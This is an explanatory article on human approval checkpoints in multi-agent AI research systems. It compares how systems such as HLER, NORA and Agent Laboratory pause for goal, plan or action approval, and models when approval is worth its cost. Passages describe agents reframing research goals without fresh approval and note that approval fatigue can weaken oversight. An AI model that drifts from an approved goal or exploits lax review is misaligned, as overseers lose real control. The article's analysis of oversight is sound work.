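# Human approval checkpoints in multi-agent research systems

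## What an approval checkpoint is and where it sits in an agent-run research project

A multi-agent research system is software in which several AI agents with different roles carry out a research project. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to search the web, run code or edit files, and can work through many steps on a single instruction. One agent, or sometimes an ordinary program, acts as the orchestrator, which divides the work among the other agents and decides what happens next.

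A multi-agent research system can turn a one-line request into a finished paper without human involvement, but many designers build in approval checkpoints, where the system must wait until a person approves, edits, selects or rejects something. The person may be reviewing the research question, the list of steps, or a single command that an agent is about to run. All of these decisions are called "approval", although they have little in common except that the system pauses for them.

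### From request to report

Suppose a personnel manager asks such a system, "Does remote work raise productivity?" The manager's company has let staff work from home for a year and must decide whether to continue, but the request doesn't mention this. The table shows what a person could decide at each of the usual stages as the system handles the request.

| Stage | What the agents do | What a person could decide |
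| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | The orchestrator receives the manager's line | What "productivity" means, if an agent asks |
| Question | An agent rewrites the line as a question that a study could answer | Whether this is the question the manager meant |
| Literature | Agents find and summarise earlier studies of home working | Whether the search missed a body of work |
| Hypotheses | Agents propose, for example, that solitary tasks benefit most | Which hypotheses to pursue |
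| Study design | Agents choose the data, the comparison and the statistical model | Whether these steps would answer the question, and at what cost |
| Execution | Agents fetch the data, then write and run the code | Whether an agent may open a certain file or buy a dataset |
| Analysis | Agents interpret the estimates and try other models | Whether the interpretation holds |
| Report | One agent drafts the paper and another criticises it | Whether the paper may go to the company's board |

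Systems divide and order these stages differently. In *Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025), a "PhD" agent and a "Postdoc" agent talk until they agree on a plan, which then serves as the instructions for preparing data and running experiments. *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), a system for empirical economics, inspects the data before generating research questions, so that its agents don't propose questions they cannot answer with that data. After a critical review of the draft, agents may also return to the experiment or even to the plan. A system need not stop for approval at every stage in the table. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026), for example, offers settings that range from no stops to approval at every stage.

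### Three readings of one request

The manager's request is underspecified, meaning it leaves out something needed to know what the user wants. "Productivity" may mean that of a worker, a company or a country, and each would lead to a different study.

If the agents study individual workers, they will look for jobs with countable results, such as closed support tickets, and compare the same people's results on home days and office days. They will need to account for the likelihood that staff save certain tasks for home. The data can come from the company's own records.

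If productivity means output per unit of labour cost, tickets per hour is no longer a sufficient measure, because staff turnover, recruitment and the time new staff take to learn the job also matter. Comparing one company with its own past is unreliable because so much else changes over a year. The agents will therefore collect the accounts of many companies and compare those that introduced home working with those that did not, before and after the change.

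The agents may also look at the economy as a whole. They will then download national statistics and compare industries where much of the work can be done from home with industries where little can. People who take a job only because it is remote matter a great deal in this study, because they could lower average output per hour while raising total output.

The answers may differ. Staff might close more tickets at home while recruits learn so slowly that the company gains nothing. The country might still gain because people who cannot commute have found work. If the manager wanted to know about companies, an excellent report on national output is close to useless for the decision. Yet nothing in the report looks wrong, because the code runs, the references exist and the conclusion follows from the data. A reviewer agent that judges the report against its stated question has no reason to object.

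In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) describe the same problem in software development, where a coding agent misunderstands a request and builds the wrong thing, and the error comes to light only at the last stage. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of agent-run research, that later stages can amplify an early error because each stage builds on the previous one's output. A request can also have more than three readings. When a researcher gave the HLER system a field (labour economics) and a population (rural women in China), it returned eight candidate questions for the researcher to choose from.

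### Four things a system may ask of a person

*MatHarness* (2026), which describes a research system for materials science, sorts human interventions by role rather than just counting them. Its categories include supplying missing information, redefining the goal and ruling out a method. A similar division into four kinds of request is useful for checkpoints in general.

*Goal approval* is a person's sign-off on the research question, aim or success criterion before agents act on it. In the example, the system would display a sentence such as "Do companies that introduce home working produce more per unit of labour cost than they otherwise would?" and wait for approval. This is the request best suited to preventing a competent study of the wrong question. It works only if the sentence is specific, because a manager who approves "the effect of remote work on productivity" has approved all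 three readings.

Approving the goal cannot prevent a weak design, a coding error or an overconfident conclusion. Zhu and Wang point out that research teams with the same data and question can reach different estimates because they model the data differently. The goal can also change after it is approved. *NORA* (2026), which describes a system for spatial data science, notes that when a dataset is unavailable or code fails, the language model may look for other data, change the analysis or reframe the research question. If the question changes and the system does not stop for approval again, the agents are pursuing a question that nobody approved.

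*Plan approval* is a person's sign-off on the steps for pursuing an agreed goal. For code, Felder and colleagues distinguish the request (the desired change), the plan (how the agent intends to make it) and the finished code (what the agent actually did). Plan approval lets the person contribute knowledge that no agent can find. The manager may know, for instance, that the company replaced its ticketing software in the same month that home working began, so ticket counts before and after are not comparable.

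A plan may also expose a misread goal, since a step such as "download national accounts" would surprise a manager who had asked about companies. But a reader without statistical training may find the steps sensible and miss what they imply about the question. Felder and colleagues observe that a list of steps does not show which steps rest on guesses, and that the agent may not follow the plan. Some checkpoints also combine the two decisions. In the case study in *MatHarness*, a person selected the proposal to pursue and approved the experiment plan at the same checkpoint. The record of a combined approval does not show which decision the person actually considered.

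A *permission prompt* is a request to approve one action, such as running a command or changing a file. *Choose a permission mode*, a page in the documentation for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, describes a manual mode in which the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In the example, an agent might ask to open the payroll database or send a questionnaire to 200 companies. Refusing the request prevents any harm from that one action. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends asking before any irreversible action, and generally not asking before actions the user can undo.

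Permission prompts offer almost no protection against a misread goal, because a useless study can consist entirely of harmless actions. A person would be right to approve every download and regression in the study of national output. A system can separate the two kinds of authority completely. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), a person approves the instructions for each run and would decide any permission request, while the research agent formulates the question itself.

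A *clarifying question* asks for missing information, not permission: "Do you mean the output of your own staff, or the performance of companies that allow home working?" One short answer can rule out two of the three studies before any work begins. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) treats such questions as an implicit form of planning, in which the agent resolves ambiguities first instead of proceeding on assumptions that the user must correct later. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that can pause when a research question has several possible interpretations, but an agent that notices only one will not ask. The manager's answer is also not a sign-off, and the agent may misunderstand it and carry on.

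These requests can occur in a single system. In Magentic-UI (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), a research prototype from Microsoft, the orchestrator asks a question if the task seems unclear, shows an editable plan and waits for the user to accept it, and later asks for a yes or no before actions that cannot be undone. The system has no separate stop for the goal, so the user approves the goal, if at all, through the plan.

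Product labels don't reliably show which kind of request a person is facing. xAI's *Plan Mode*, the documentation for another coding agent, explains that the agent may enter its planning mode unprompted when a task looks ambiguous, and that this is not a permission prompt. In Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, an agent in a team can send the lead agent a "plan approval request", which the software approves on arrival, without review. This is not an approval checkpoint in the sense used here, because no person makes the decision.

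### What changes when there are several agents

A single agent that misreads a request wastes its own work, but an orchestrator that does so passes the mistake on to other agents. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes the common arrangement for search and research: a lead agent analyses the query and starts several subagents, which investigate different parts of it in parallel. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents cooperate efficiently insofar as they can treat each other as tools, with a well-defined prompt going in and a well-defined result coming out. But a well-defined prompt can also hide the orchestrator's mistake. Suppose a manager asks about companies and the orchestrator takes the question to be about industries. A subagent told to "collect output per hour by industry since 2015" may never see the manager's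 request, so it can't tell that the orchestrator misread it. Even if ten subagents return consistent results, their agreement isn't evidence that the question was right, since all ten got it from the orchestrator.

The cost of a late correction rises accordingly. Commitment is the share of work already done that depends on a given assumption and is lost if the assumption is wrong. In the example it starts low, because a reading list on home working is of some use for any of the three studies. It climbs once ten agents have downloaded and cleaned industry statistics. Mozannar and colleagues argue on these grounds for resolving misunderstandings before execution, which in their setting can last from minutes to hours. (Whether a particular stop is worth the interruption also depends on the value of information, meaning how much better the expected result becomes if the agents learn a fact before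 acting.)

Approving actions one at a time is difficult because there are so many of them. If each worker takes 40 actions an hour that need permission, one worker produces a prompt every 90 seconds, which a patient person could manage, but ten workers produce one every nine seconds. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, that wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. At the same assumed rate, such a team would produce about eleven prompts a second. People fixed in advance the 60 statements to be proved, and a classifier (a separate model that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable), rather than a person, checked every command and file edit before it ran.

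Even well below that scale, designers must account for approval fatigue, in which people scrutinize requests less as they are asked to approve more of them. A project's main goal, by contrast, is one short text however many workers there are. This is a reason to focus scarce human attention on the goal, but the other checks are still needed. A worker with the right goal can still delete the payroll table. The orchestrator also keeps creating smaller goals as it divides the work, such as "measure how long recruits take to learn the job", and a worker can misread one of these even if the manager carefully approved the main question.

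### Two claims to test separately

The first claim made for checkpoints is that they improve the research. An experimenter can test this by running the same requests with and without a checkpoint and comparing the results. The outcome depends heavily on the standard used to judge them. A journal referee would assess the methods and the writing, and might score the study of national output highly. The manager would ask whether the report helps with the decision about home working.

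The second claim is that checkpoints keep a person in control of what the agents do. The quality of the paper is weak evidence for this. Control requires that the person understands what they are being asked to approve, that a refusal changes what happens, and that the agents then keep to what was approved. It also requires calibrated trust, which means trusting a plan or result when it is right and distrusting it when it is wrong. Records help establish part of this. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes that a system log who made each decision, when, why and on which version of the work, so that an auditor can later reconstruct it. Such a log proves that somebody approved, but not that they read carefully, a reservation Felder and colleagues also make about approval in general.

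Either claim can be true without the other. A manager may have full control and use it to make the research worse, for example by insisting on the study of individual workers because it is likely to favour home working. An agent may write a sharper question because it has to show it to the manager, and this may improve the report even if the manager clicks "approve" without looking.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these claims. Decision theory gives conditions under which a question to the user is worth asking. Some experiments replace the person with a simulated user (a language model that answers the agents' questions) or a scripted intervention (guidance written in advance and inserted at a set stage). Researchers can repeat these experiments many times and vary the timing exactly, but they learn little from them about human attention. Studies with real participants, usually small groups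 and often working on programming tasks, measure how people review plans and actions. Other studies ask experts to judge research ideas before and after somebody has carried them out, which tests whether a person at an early checkpoint could know enough to choose well. Usage data and interviews record what people do with checkpoints in their own work, but there is seldom a comparison group to show what would have happened without the checkpoints.

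## Where existing research systems ask for approval

Published research systems stop for human input as rarely as once per project or as often as after every subtask. In others, the person approves a set of limits in advance, or the software stops only when it cannot resolve a problem. The number of stops is a poor guide to how much the person decides, because a researcher who picks one question out of eight may have more say over the study than one who clicks "proceed" six times.

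### One plan to confirm

Commercial research assistants, which search for sources and write a report rather than run experiments, typically ask for approval before the search starts. In Google's Gemini, the user types a question and the software drafts a research plan. According to the January 2026 version of Google's page *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps*, the user can click "Edit plan" to change the draft and then clicks "Start research" to begin the search.

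OpenAI's product gives the user a few more chances to intervene. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, a help page from late November 2026, ChatGPT may first ask clarifying questions to confirm the user's goals. It then proposes a plan, which the user can change before the research begins. During the run, the user can interrupt to adjust the focus or the sources. The page does not specify whether the software waits for explicit approval or starts if the user does nothing. When the research draws on connected apps, such as a company's document store, the software only reads from them, so the user has few risky actions to approve.

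Neither product has a separate step for approving the goal, so the user has to spot any misreading of it in the plan. This matters less when a report takes ten minutes, because a user who notices the mistake only in the result can ask again.

### Two gates in HLER

HLER, the system for empirical economics that Zhu and Wang published in March 2026, has one approval gate at the research question and another at publication. Before the question gate, a data audit agent reads the structure of the available datasets and lists their variables. A profiling agent computes summary statistics, looks for missing values and flags likely statistical problems. A question agent uses both results to write several candidate questions, and a screening agent scores each for feasibility. The researcher then chooses one or, if none will do, changes the constraints and asks for another round.

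The case study on rural women in China used data from a health and nutrition survey with 285 variables and 57,203 observations. The profiling agent found that income was missing for 23% of observations. Seven of the eight candidate questions met every feasibility criterion. The researcher chose the question that the software had ranked first, whether more education reduces the "occupational gender gap among rural women in China".

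Read literally, this question makes little sense, because a gender gap is a difference between men and women and can't be measured among women alone. The main analysis addressed a different question, how people's education related to their type of occupation. Feasibility screening can establish that the variables exist and that the design suits the data. The human gate is there partly so that someone can notice when a question is confused, but nobody did in this case.

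After the choice, the agents collect the data, select and fit a statistical model, and write and criticise the paper, all without stopping for approval. In the case study, the reviewer agent flagged that cause and effect might run the other way and asked for further analyses, and the paper went through three revisions. The researcher returns only to decide on publication. Nobody approves the statistical design beforehand, even though such choices can change the estimate.

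A run takes 20 to 25 minutes and costs between $0.80 and $1.50, so a researcher who dislikes the design can easily start again. But because runs are cheap, a researcher could also be tempted to try many questions and, at the publication gate, publish only the one with a statistically significant answer, a danger Zhu and Wang acknowledge. HLER logs the questions that the researcher did not pursue, which would help an auditor detect such selection but does not prevent it.

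HLER's best-known figures come from a comparison of questions written with and without a description of the data, so they do not measure the value of either gate. When Zhu and Wang gave the question agent the audit and the statistical profile, 69 of its 79 questions (87%) were feasible. When they gave the same model only the dataset's name and a broad description of the field, 34 of 82 (41%) were. Two researchers judged feasibility by whether the variables existed, the design fitted the data and the system's methods could answer the question. Without the data description, the most common fault was a variable that the dataset did not contain.

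The researchers judged all the questions the model wrote, not just the ones a person selected, so the difference between 87% and 41% shows the effect of telling agents what the data contain. Of the 14 runs, 12 produced a finished and reviewed manuscript, and the other two failed because a statistical model did not converge. All 14 had the human gates, so we can't tell how many would have finished without them.

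One could test the question gate by giving the agents the same data description in every run. A person would choose the question in half the runs, and the software would use its top-ranked candidate in the other half. In the case study of rural women, both procedures would have led to the same question.

### From nine checkpoints to one after every subtask

*NORA*, published in May 2026, describes a system for spatial data science with nine checkpoints:

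1. At launch, the person answers an interview about the topic, the target journal and the constraints.
2. After the literature review, the person selects a research idea.
3. Before certain downloads, the person authorises the use of a login or access key, or the transfer of a very large file.
4. Before the agents substitute synthetic data for real data, the person must agree.
5. During automated criticism of the work, which can last four rounds, the person can give guidance in each round.
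6. If the work is blocked because a step has violated the system's rules, the person decides how to proceed.
7. Before the agents write the paper, the person approves a report of the findings.
8. Before the software draws certain diagrams, the person approves the instructions for them.
9. Before submission, the person gives a final confirmation.

Only the interview and the choice of idea settle the goal in advance. The stops for downloads and synthetic data are closer to permission prompts and occur only when needed. The synthetic data stop protects the research itself, since a study of invented crime figures could look as complete as a study of real ones. In a case study on predicting crime in Atlanta, the software failed to reach the police data and reported that it was missing. The researcher then supplied the real file.

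In a second case study, agents used old street photographs of North Wildwood, a town on a barrier island in New Jersey, to estimate how high the ground floors of its houses are, which matters for flood risk. The researcher intervened about a dozen times, mostly to help with technical problems that none of the nine checkpoints covers, such as pointing the agents to the right code and freeing up memory when a program failed. One intervention did resemble a permission decision. The researcher refused a request for an access key to an outside elevation dataset and told the agents to use the elevations already stored with the photographs.

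The agents took their list of buildings from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain, without recognising that its coverage of the town was incomplete. They missed roughly 80 usable panoramas, which affected every later statistic. A person approving a download at a checkpoint decides only whether the agents may fetch the file, without checking that it covers the town.

Agent Laboratory, which Schmidgall and colleagues released in January 2025, has a "co-pilot" mode in which a person reviews the agents' work at the end of each subtask, from the literature review through planning, data preparation and experiments to interpreting the results and writing the report. The reviewer can let the agents proceed or have them repeat the subtask with notes, for instance to include a paper or technique they missed.

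The person supplies the research idea, so the system does not propose its own question. The agents may still misunderstand the idea, and the reviewer has to infer their interpretation from the papers they collected and the plan they wrote. The reviewer sees the plan before the agents act on it, but sees the experiments only after they have run. Rejecting the experiments at that point can keep a bad result out of the paper but cannot recover the computing time.

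### Approving limits in advance

Reviewing every step is impractical when an agent makes hundreds of small decisions overnight. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) took a different approach in a self-driving laboratory, where software chooses and runs experiments on real instruments. Their agent worked on a plate of 28 small wells, most of which held a different recipe for making a dye. It had to decide which well to sample next, send the sample to a measuring instrument and interpret the result.

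Before such a campaign, a chemist states the requirements and the agent drafts the limits. The chemist then approves the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the volume of each injection, the total number of injections and the wells the agent may use. A separate switch allows the agent to act. From then on, the agent chooses measurements without further approval, and software checks each request before it reaches the instrument. In the trial, the agent's longest period of work without a message from the researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results.

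The checks refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls. In one case, the agent tried to use the instrument before the researcher switched it on. The other 11 involved duplicate requests, a busy instrument or a full queue. No request used an unapproved method. The log shows that the checks worked, but it provides little evidence of how they would perform against an agent that repeatedly tried to exceed its limits.

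The limits also differ in how well software can enforce them. A program can count injections and check whether a well is on the list, but deciding whether a measurement serves the objective takes judgement. None of the refusals was based on that judgement.

About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher decided to have every well measured and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface offered no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign record, outside the approval step. The researcher was entitled to change the limit, but if a system handles only the original approval, legitimate changes have to be made outside it, where an illegitimate change would look much the same. The approval also did not cover 11 injections made before the campaign began, which did not count towards its limit.

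Liu and colleagues later replayed the stored measurements with different injection budgets. Under tight budgets, the agent chose the most informative wells and typically measured the best recipe at about its seventh injection. In a single run with enough budget for all 28 wells, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best recipe only at the 21st injection. A generous limit may therefore change how the agent searches, which the person approving it might not expect.

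*PACE-SIMS* (Ievlev, Hare and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for an instrument that fires ions at a material and analyses the fragments. Each measurement destroys the spot it examines, so the agent cannot repeat a bad one in the same place. The researcher describes the scientific question, the samples, the required data quality and what the agent should do when a measurement falls short. The agent turns this into a plan, which the researcher reviews by asking "are these the right measurements to answer the questions?" The agent then writes an executable version, which the researcher reviews for safety before manually starting the run. Splitting the review keeps a long list of instrument settings from distracting the researcher from whether the study makes sense.

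The approved plan also sets when the run will pause. In the trial, the run paused after every measurement. But in a study of how atoms spread through a heated material, the time between measurements is part of the experiment and a pause would spoil it, so the pause would come after the whole series.

The agent, not the researcher, decides what to do at these pauses, so most of them are not approval checkpoints in the sense used here. The plan allows the agent to accept the measurement, correct a setting by a formula agreed in advance, retry once at a spare location, or stop and call for help.

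The trial covered four films and took 8.1 hours and 35 measurements. The agent had to collect between 50 and 60 data points across a thin layer in each film. Its first setting gave 48 points on the second film, 66 on the third and 45 on the fourth, and it corrected the setting each time. The researcher's approval of a rule for changing the setting worked better than approval of one fixed setting would have, because a fixed setting would have missed the target on three of the four films.

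The agent called for help once, after the ion source failed during a measurement and the repeat gave signals about 30% too low. It judged the fault persistent and paused the run until an operator realigned the source. The operator spent 40 minutes at the instrument in total. This division of labour suits a study in which a good result can be defined numerically. A goal such as "a useful answer for the company's board" would be much harder to specify in such a plan.

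### Stopping only when something is in doubt

*Rethinking the AI Scientist* describes a system that works in cycles of searching, analysis and reflection. In its semi-autonomous mode, an agent decides after each cycle whether to continue or consult the user. It is meant to pause in seven situations. Three concern the direction of the research: the user's intent is ambiguous, the possible next steps lead in incompatible directions, or the next step is a complex analysis that the user did not request. The agent should also pause when findings contradict each other or support several competing conclusions. Finally, it should pause when the hypothesis has become stable or when the question already has a sufficient answer, so that more work would add little.

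When the system pauses, it presents its current hypothesis and the tasks it proposes to do next. The user can approve them, keep the hypothesis but change the tasks, add data, or revise the objective. By default, this mode allows at most five cycles. A fully autonomous mode allows 20 cycles without pausing. The user defines success at the start, and the work ends when the planning agent has no further steps to propose or the limit is reached. The definition of success is therefore very important, because nobody will revisit it until the report arrives.

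The triggers sound sensible, but their reliability is unknown. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* reports benchmark results only for the agent that analyses data. These results do not measure how often the system pauses when it should, or how often it pauses unnecessarily.

*AutoResearchClaw* has a mechanism called SmartPause that uses a threshold instead of a list of situations to decide when to ask for approval. At each stage, the system estimates its own uncertainty and stops for the researcher if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The threshold depends on the researcher's past decisions. If the researcher often overrides the agents' hypotheses but always approves their reading lists, the system will stop more readily at hypotheses and eventually handle reading lists without approval.

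This could save a person from many pointless approvals, but it could also make approval fatigue permanent. If the manager stops reading the lists and approves them out of habit, the history looks the same as if every list had been excellent, and the system will ask less often. An occasional compulsory review, or a list with a deliberate error in it, would help distinguish habitual approval from good lists. *AutoResearchClaw* compares seven settings with different amounts of human involvement, but none isolates the effect of SmartPause.

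Both designs, like clarifying questions, depend on an agent noticing that something is in doubt. A fixed checkpoint avoids this weakness because it occurs whether or not the agent sees a problem.

### Changing course during the run

*MatHarness* records in unusual detail how a project's goal can change after work has begun. Over several weeks, its agents studied copper that contains a little zinc, a material related to industrial catalysts. The aim was to find out whether molecules that stick to the surface during a reaction pull the zinc toward the surface or push it deeper. The agents made 13,679 tool calls, and people intervened 16 times. Nine of these interventions were approvals at points where the work could go in different directions, and two changed the goal.

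The original goal was to find out which molecules have which effect. The new goal also covered the crystal's geometry, because different faces seemed to behave differently. A molecule called formate appeared to draw zinc up on one face and drive it down on another. An auditor agent later pointed out that the calculations for the two faces also differed in how densely formate covered the surface. Further calculations showed that sparse formate drew zinc up on both faces, and the claim was withdrawn. Part of the reason for changing the goal was therefore mistaken, although geometry still mattered in other ways.

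It is unclear who made this change. The list of human interventions records it as steering by a person, but the project narrative describes it as the system's own response to the evidence, which the auditor then reviewed. At another decision point, a person authorised the agents to extend the work from copper with a little zinc to zinc with a little copper, which the original objective did not mention. This changed the scope of the study but did not count as a change of goal.

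These details are visible only because MatHarness requires people to act through recorded messages, approvals and rejections, and doesn't let them edit files or guide the agents off the record. The auditor also checks whether a new goal still connects to the original one and whether evidence or an explicit human instruction supports the change. Evidence can therefore support a change without a human instruction, although the design also calls for people to confirm major changes of hypothesis.

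*Enterprise Deep Research* (Prabhakar, Ram and colleagues, 2025) lets users change course without stopping the work. The system turns a request into three to five initial tasks and shows them in a list that it updates as it works. The user can write a message at any time, such as "focus on peer-reviewed sources". After the current round of searches ends, the orchestrator reads the message and adds, cancels or reorders tasks. Tasks from the user's messages get the highest priority, above those from the original request.

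The manager might glance at the list, notice a task about national statistics, and redirect the next round with one sentence. But the manager has to be watching. The system does not need an answer to continue, so this is steering rather than approval. Prabhakar and colleagues obtained their main benchmark results without human steering, so those results do not show whether steering improves the reports.

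### The choices behind a checkpoint

The table compares what these systems put in front of a person and what happens if the person does not respond.

| System | What the person sees | Possible answers | If the person does nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, Gemini | A research plan | Edit, start | The search does not start |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | A research plan, sometimes questions | Edit, answer, interrupt later | Not specified |
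| Zhu and Wang, HLER | Candidate questions, later a finished paper | Choose, request new candidates, publish or not | The run waits |
| *NORA* | Nine kinds of item, from idea to submission | Depends on the checkpoint | The run waits |
| Schmidgall and colleagues, Agent Laboratory | The result of each subtask | Proceed, repeat with notes | The run waits |
| Liu and colleagues | Limits for a campaign | Approve, switch off, stop | Once approved, work continues within the limits |
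| Ievlev and colleagues | A plan, its executable form, serious faults | Revise, approve, give instructions | Once launched, work continues unless the agent has called for help |
| *Rethinking the AI Scientist* | A hypothesis and the next tasks | Approve, change tasks, add data, change the objective | Work continues unless a trigger applies |
| *AutoResearchClaw*, SmartPause | A decision the system is unsure about | Approve, override | Work continues unless uncertainty is high |
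| *MatHarness* | Proposals at forks in the work | Approve, reject, send guidance | Work continues between forks |
| Prabhakar and colleagues | A live task list | Send a message | Work continues |

A designer first has to decide what to show the approver. A research question is short enough to read carefully, while a plan reveals more about what the agents will do. Extra information can help the approver decide, but it can also replace some of their own judgement. When the HLER researcher chose the top-ranked question, the ranking may have confirmed an independent judgement or replaced it, and the record of the choice doesn't show which.

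Offering several proposals can reveal a misunderstanding that a single proposal would not. If the manager saw one question about workers, one about companies and one about the whole economy, the ambiguity would be obvious. Eight questions about workers would not reveal it, so the variety of proposals matters more than their number. Software may also remove the variety before anyone sees it. In NORA's Atlanta study, the agents produced twelve ideas, cut them to six and merged the best three into a single proposal, which the researcher then approved.

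The ways a manager can respond at a checkpoint determine whose words guide the work. A manager who edits the question directly knows exactly what it now says, while one who sends a note depends on an agent to interpret it. Prabhakar and colleagues' system also combines several waiting messages into one instruction, which could lose a qualification that the user cared about. The simplest remedy is to show the revised text again before continuing, as in Ievlev and colleagues' system, which revises a plan in dialogue with the researcher until they approve it.

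The system also needs a rule for what to do when nobody replies. If it waits, a question that arises at midnight may hold up the work until morning. If it continues, a person who has gone home has in effect agreed to everything. In Ievlev and colleagues' design, routine measurements go ahead without a reply, but a serious fault holds the run. The same approach could work for goals. While the agents wait for the manager, they might continue their general reading about remote work but hold off on buying industry data.

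A system also needs to define what each approval covers, which may be one download, all work up to the next gate, or a whole campaign. With SmartPause, an approval can affect later projects because it makes the system less likely to ask again. A person can consent to this only if the interface explains it.

The boundary between a new method and a new goal is the hardest to draw. After a failed experiment, the agents in AutoResearchClaw can abandon their approach and return to generating hypotheses. The system's "Gate-Only" setting pauses for approval at the literature, experimental design and final quality review stages, but not at the hypothesis stage. A person using that setting might therefore first see the new hypothesis in the experimental design.

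A reasonable rule is to require new approval whenever a change would alter what counts as an answer. Suppose the manager has approved a study of remote work and productivity that uses company accounts. The agents can replace an unavailable source of accounts without asking, since that changes only the plan. If they switch to counting support tickets because the company has those on file, they have changed the goal and need new approval, even if the report keeps its title. To apply the rule, the system must record the approved question in specific wording and compare later work with it.

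## Theory: when approval is worth its cost

An approval checkpoint takes a person's time and gives them a chance to prevent a mistake. Decision theory treats this as trading time for information, which is valuable only if it could change what the agents do next. The idea dates from the 1960s. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model agents, which must repeatedly choose between asking the user a question and continuing the task.

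The agent lists what the user might mean, gives each possibility a probability and finds the action with the best expected result. For every question it could ask, it then simulates the likely answers, revises the probabilities and finds the best action again. The value of a question is the expected result after the answer minus the expected result of acting without asking. The agent asks only if this value outweighs the burden on the user.

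Suppose, with invented numbers, that the orchestrator handling the manager's request about remote work puts the chance that the manager means companies at 70%, workers at 20% and the whole economy at 10%. The right study is worth ten hours of work to the manager, and either of the others is worth nothing. If the agents start at once, they will study companies, for an expected value of seven hours. A correct answer to "which do you mean?" raises this to ten, so the question is worth three hours. A question about the report's length might be worth nothing, even if the agents have no idea what the answer is, because the answer would not change the study.

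Uncertainty alone is therefore a poor guide to when to ask, because the stakes matter too. Dong and colleagues tested this with two guessing games, in which identifying a disease earned ten times as many points as identifying an animal. Their agent asked more questions about the diseases. They also found that when the number of questions was fixed in advance, asking more helped only up to a point, after which extra questions lowered the net score. But the agent's choices depend on the accuracy of its probability estimates. When the penalty for each question was very high, the best policy was to ask nothing, which scored 0, yet the agent still asked and scored −0.96.

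### From a question to an approval

The calculation above assumes that the manager's answer is correct. At a goal checkpoint, the manager reads a proposed research question and may overlook that it is the wrong one, or change a question that was right. Approval is worth its cost when

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × H

where

- p is the chance that the proposed goal is wrong
- d is the chance that the reviewer notices a wrong goal and corrects it
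- L is the loss that the correction avoids
- c is the cost of the review
- f is the chance that the reviewer spoils a good goal
- H is the loss from spoiling it.

The left side is the expected saving. The right side is the time spent on every review plus the expected damage from bad corrections. For example, a manager might replace a good question about companies with one about support tickets because tickets are easy to count.

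For example, if p is 0.3, d is 0.6 and L is ten hours, the expected saving is 0.3 × 0.6 × 10 = 1.8 hours. If the review takes a quarter of an hour, f is 0.1 and H is five hours, the expected time lost is 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.6 hours. The checkpoint therefore saves 1.2 hours on average, while an instant and perfectly reliable answer would save three.

The result depends heavily on d and how many agents work towards the same goal. The table assumes that ten workers multiply both L and H by ten, while the manager still needs only 15 minutes to read one research question.

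| Chance of catching a wrong goal (d) | Net gain with one worker | Net gain with ten workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 2.1 hours | 23.25 hours |
| 0.6 | 1.2 hours | 14.25 hours |
| 0.2 | 0 | 2.25 hours |
| 0.1 | −0.3 hours | −0.75 hours |

More workers make a competent review more valuable, because the reading time stays the same while the saving grows. They don't make a poor review worthwhile, because at a d of 0.1 the manager does more harm to good goals than they prevent by reviewing bad ones, and having ten workers multiplies that harm.

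The table also values an agent's hour the same as the manager's, which is often wrong. If the manager values an agent's hour at a tenth of their own, L falls to one hour and H to half an hour. The single-worker checkpoint then saves 0.18 hours but takes 0.285, so it is no longer worthwhile. A run of the HLER system costs less than two dollars, so computing time hardly matters there. The larger loss is the time a researcher spends on the finished paper before realising that it answers a different question, or the bad decision that follows if they never realise.

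c should also include waiting time, since a 15-minute review can delay the project overnight. p depends on what happened before the checkpoint. With the other numbers unchanged, approval is worthwhile only if p is above about 12%. A good clarifying question at the start could bring p below that level, and a second stop to confirm the answer would then waste time on average.

The formula covers only the first of the two claims made for checkpoints, that they improve the research. A company may require a sign-off because somebody must be accountable for how the study uses staff records, even if the sign-off saves no time.

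### Why a late correction is worth less

L also shrinks as the work proceeds. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, describe this with a simple model of commitment. For any missing item i, such as the goal or a data source,

V<sub>i</sub>(t) ≤ V<sub>i</sub>(0) × (1 − C<sub>i</sub>(t))

Here V<sub>i</sub>(t) is the value of learning the item at time t, V<sub>i</sub>(0) is that value at the start, and C<sub>i</sub>(t) is the commitment, a number between 0 and 1. If learning the goal is worth three hours at the start, learning it once commitment reaches 0.6 is worth at most 1.2 hours.

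Gulati and colleagues define commitment as the fraction of the agent's actions so far that depend on the item. Taken literally, this means that if the first action depends on the goal, commitment is already 1 and a correction at the second action is worthless. The formula makes more sense if commitment means the share of the original benefit that earlier actions have made unattainable.

They expect commitment to grow at different speeds for different kinds of information. Information about the goal should lose value fastest, because the goal shapes the choice of approach and all the work that follows. For example, the orchestrator's decision to study the whole economy determines which literature the agents read, which data they download and which statistical model they fit. Background knowledge about the field should lose value in a similar way.

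Information about input data should lose value more slowly. If the manager forgot to say which database holds the company accounts, the agents can still review the literature and design the comparison, because only the steps that use the data depend on the answer. They may also find the database themselves. Constraints are harder to predict, because an agent may not notice a rule until it has broken it. If the manager mentions only at the end that no personal data may leave the company, repairing the study may take more work than the improvement to the result justifies.

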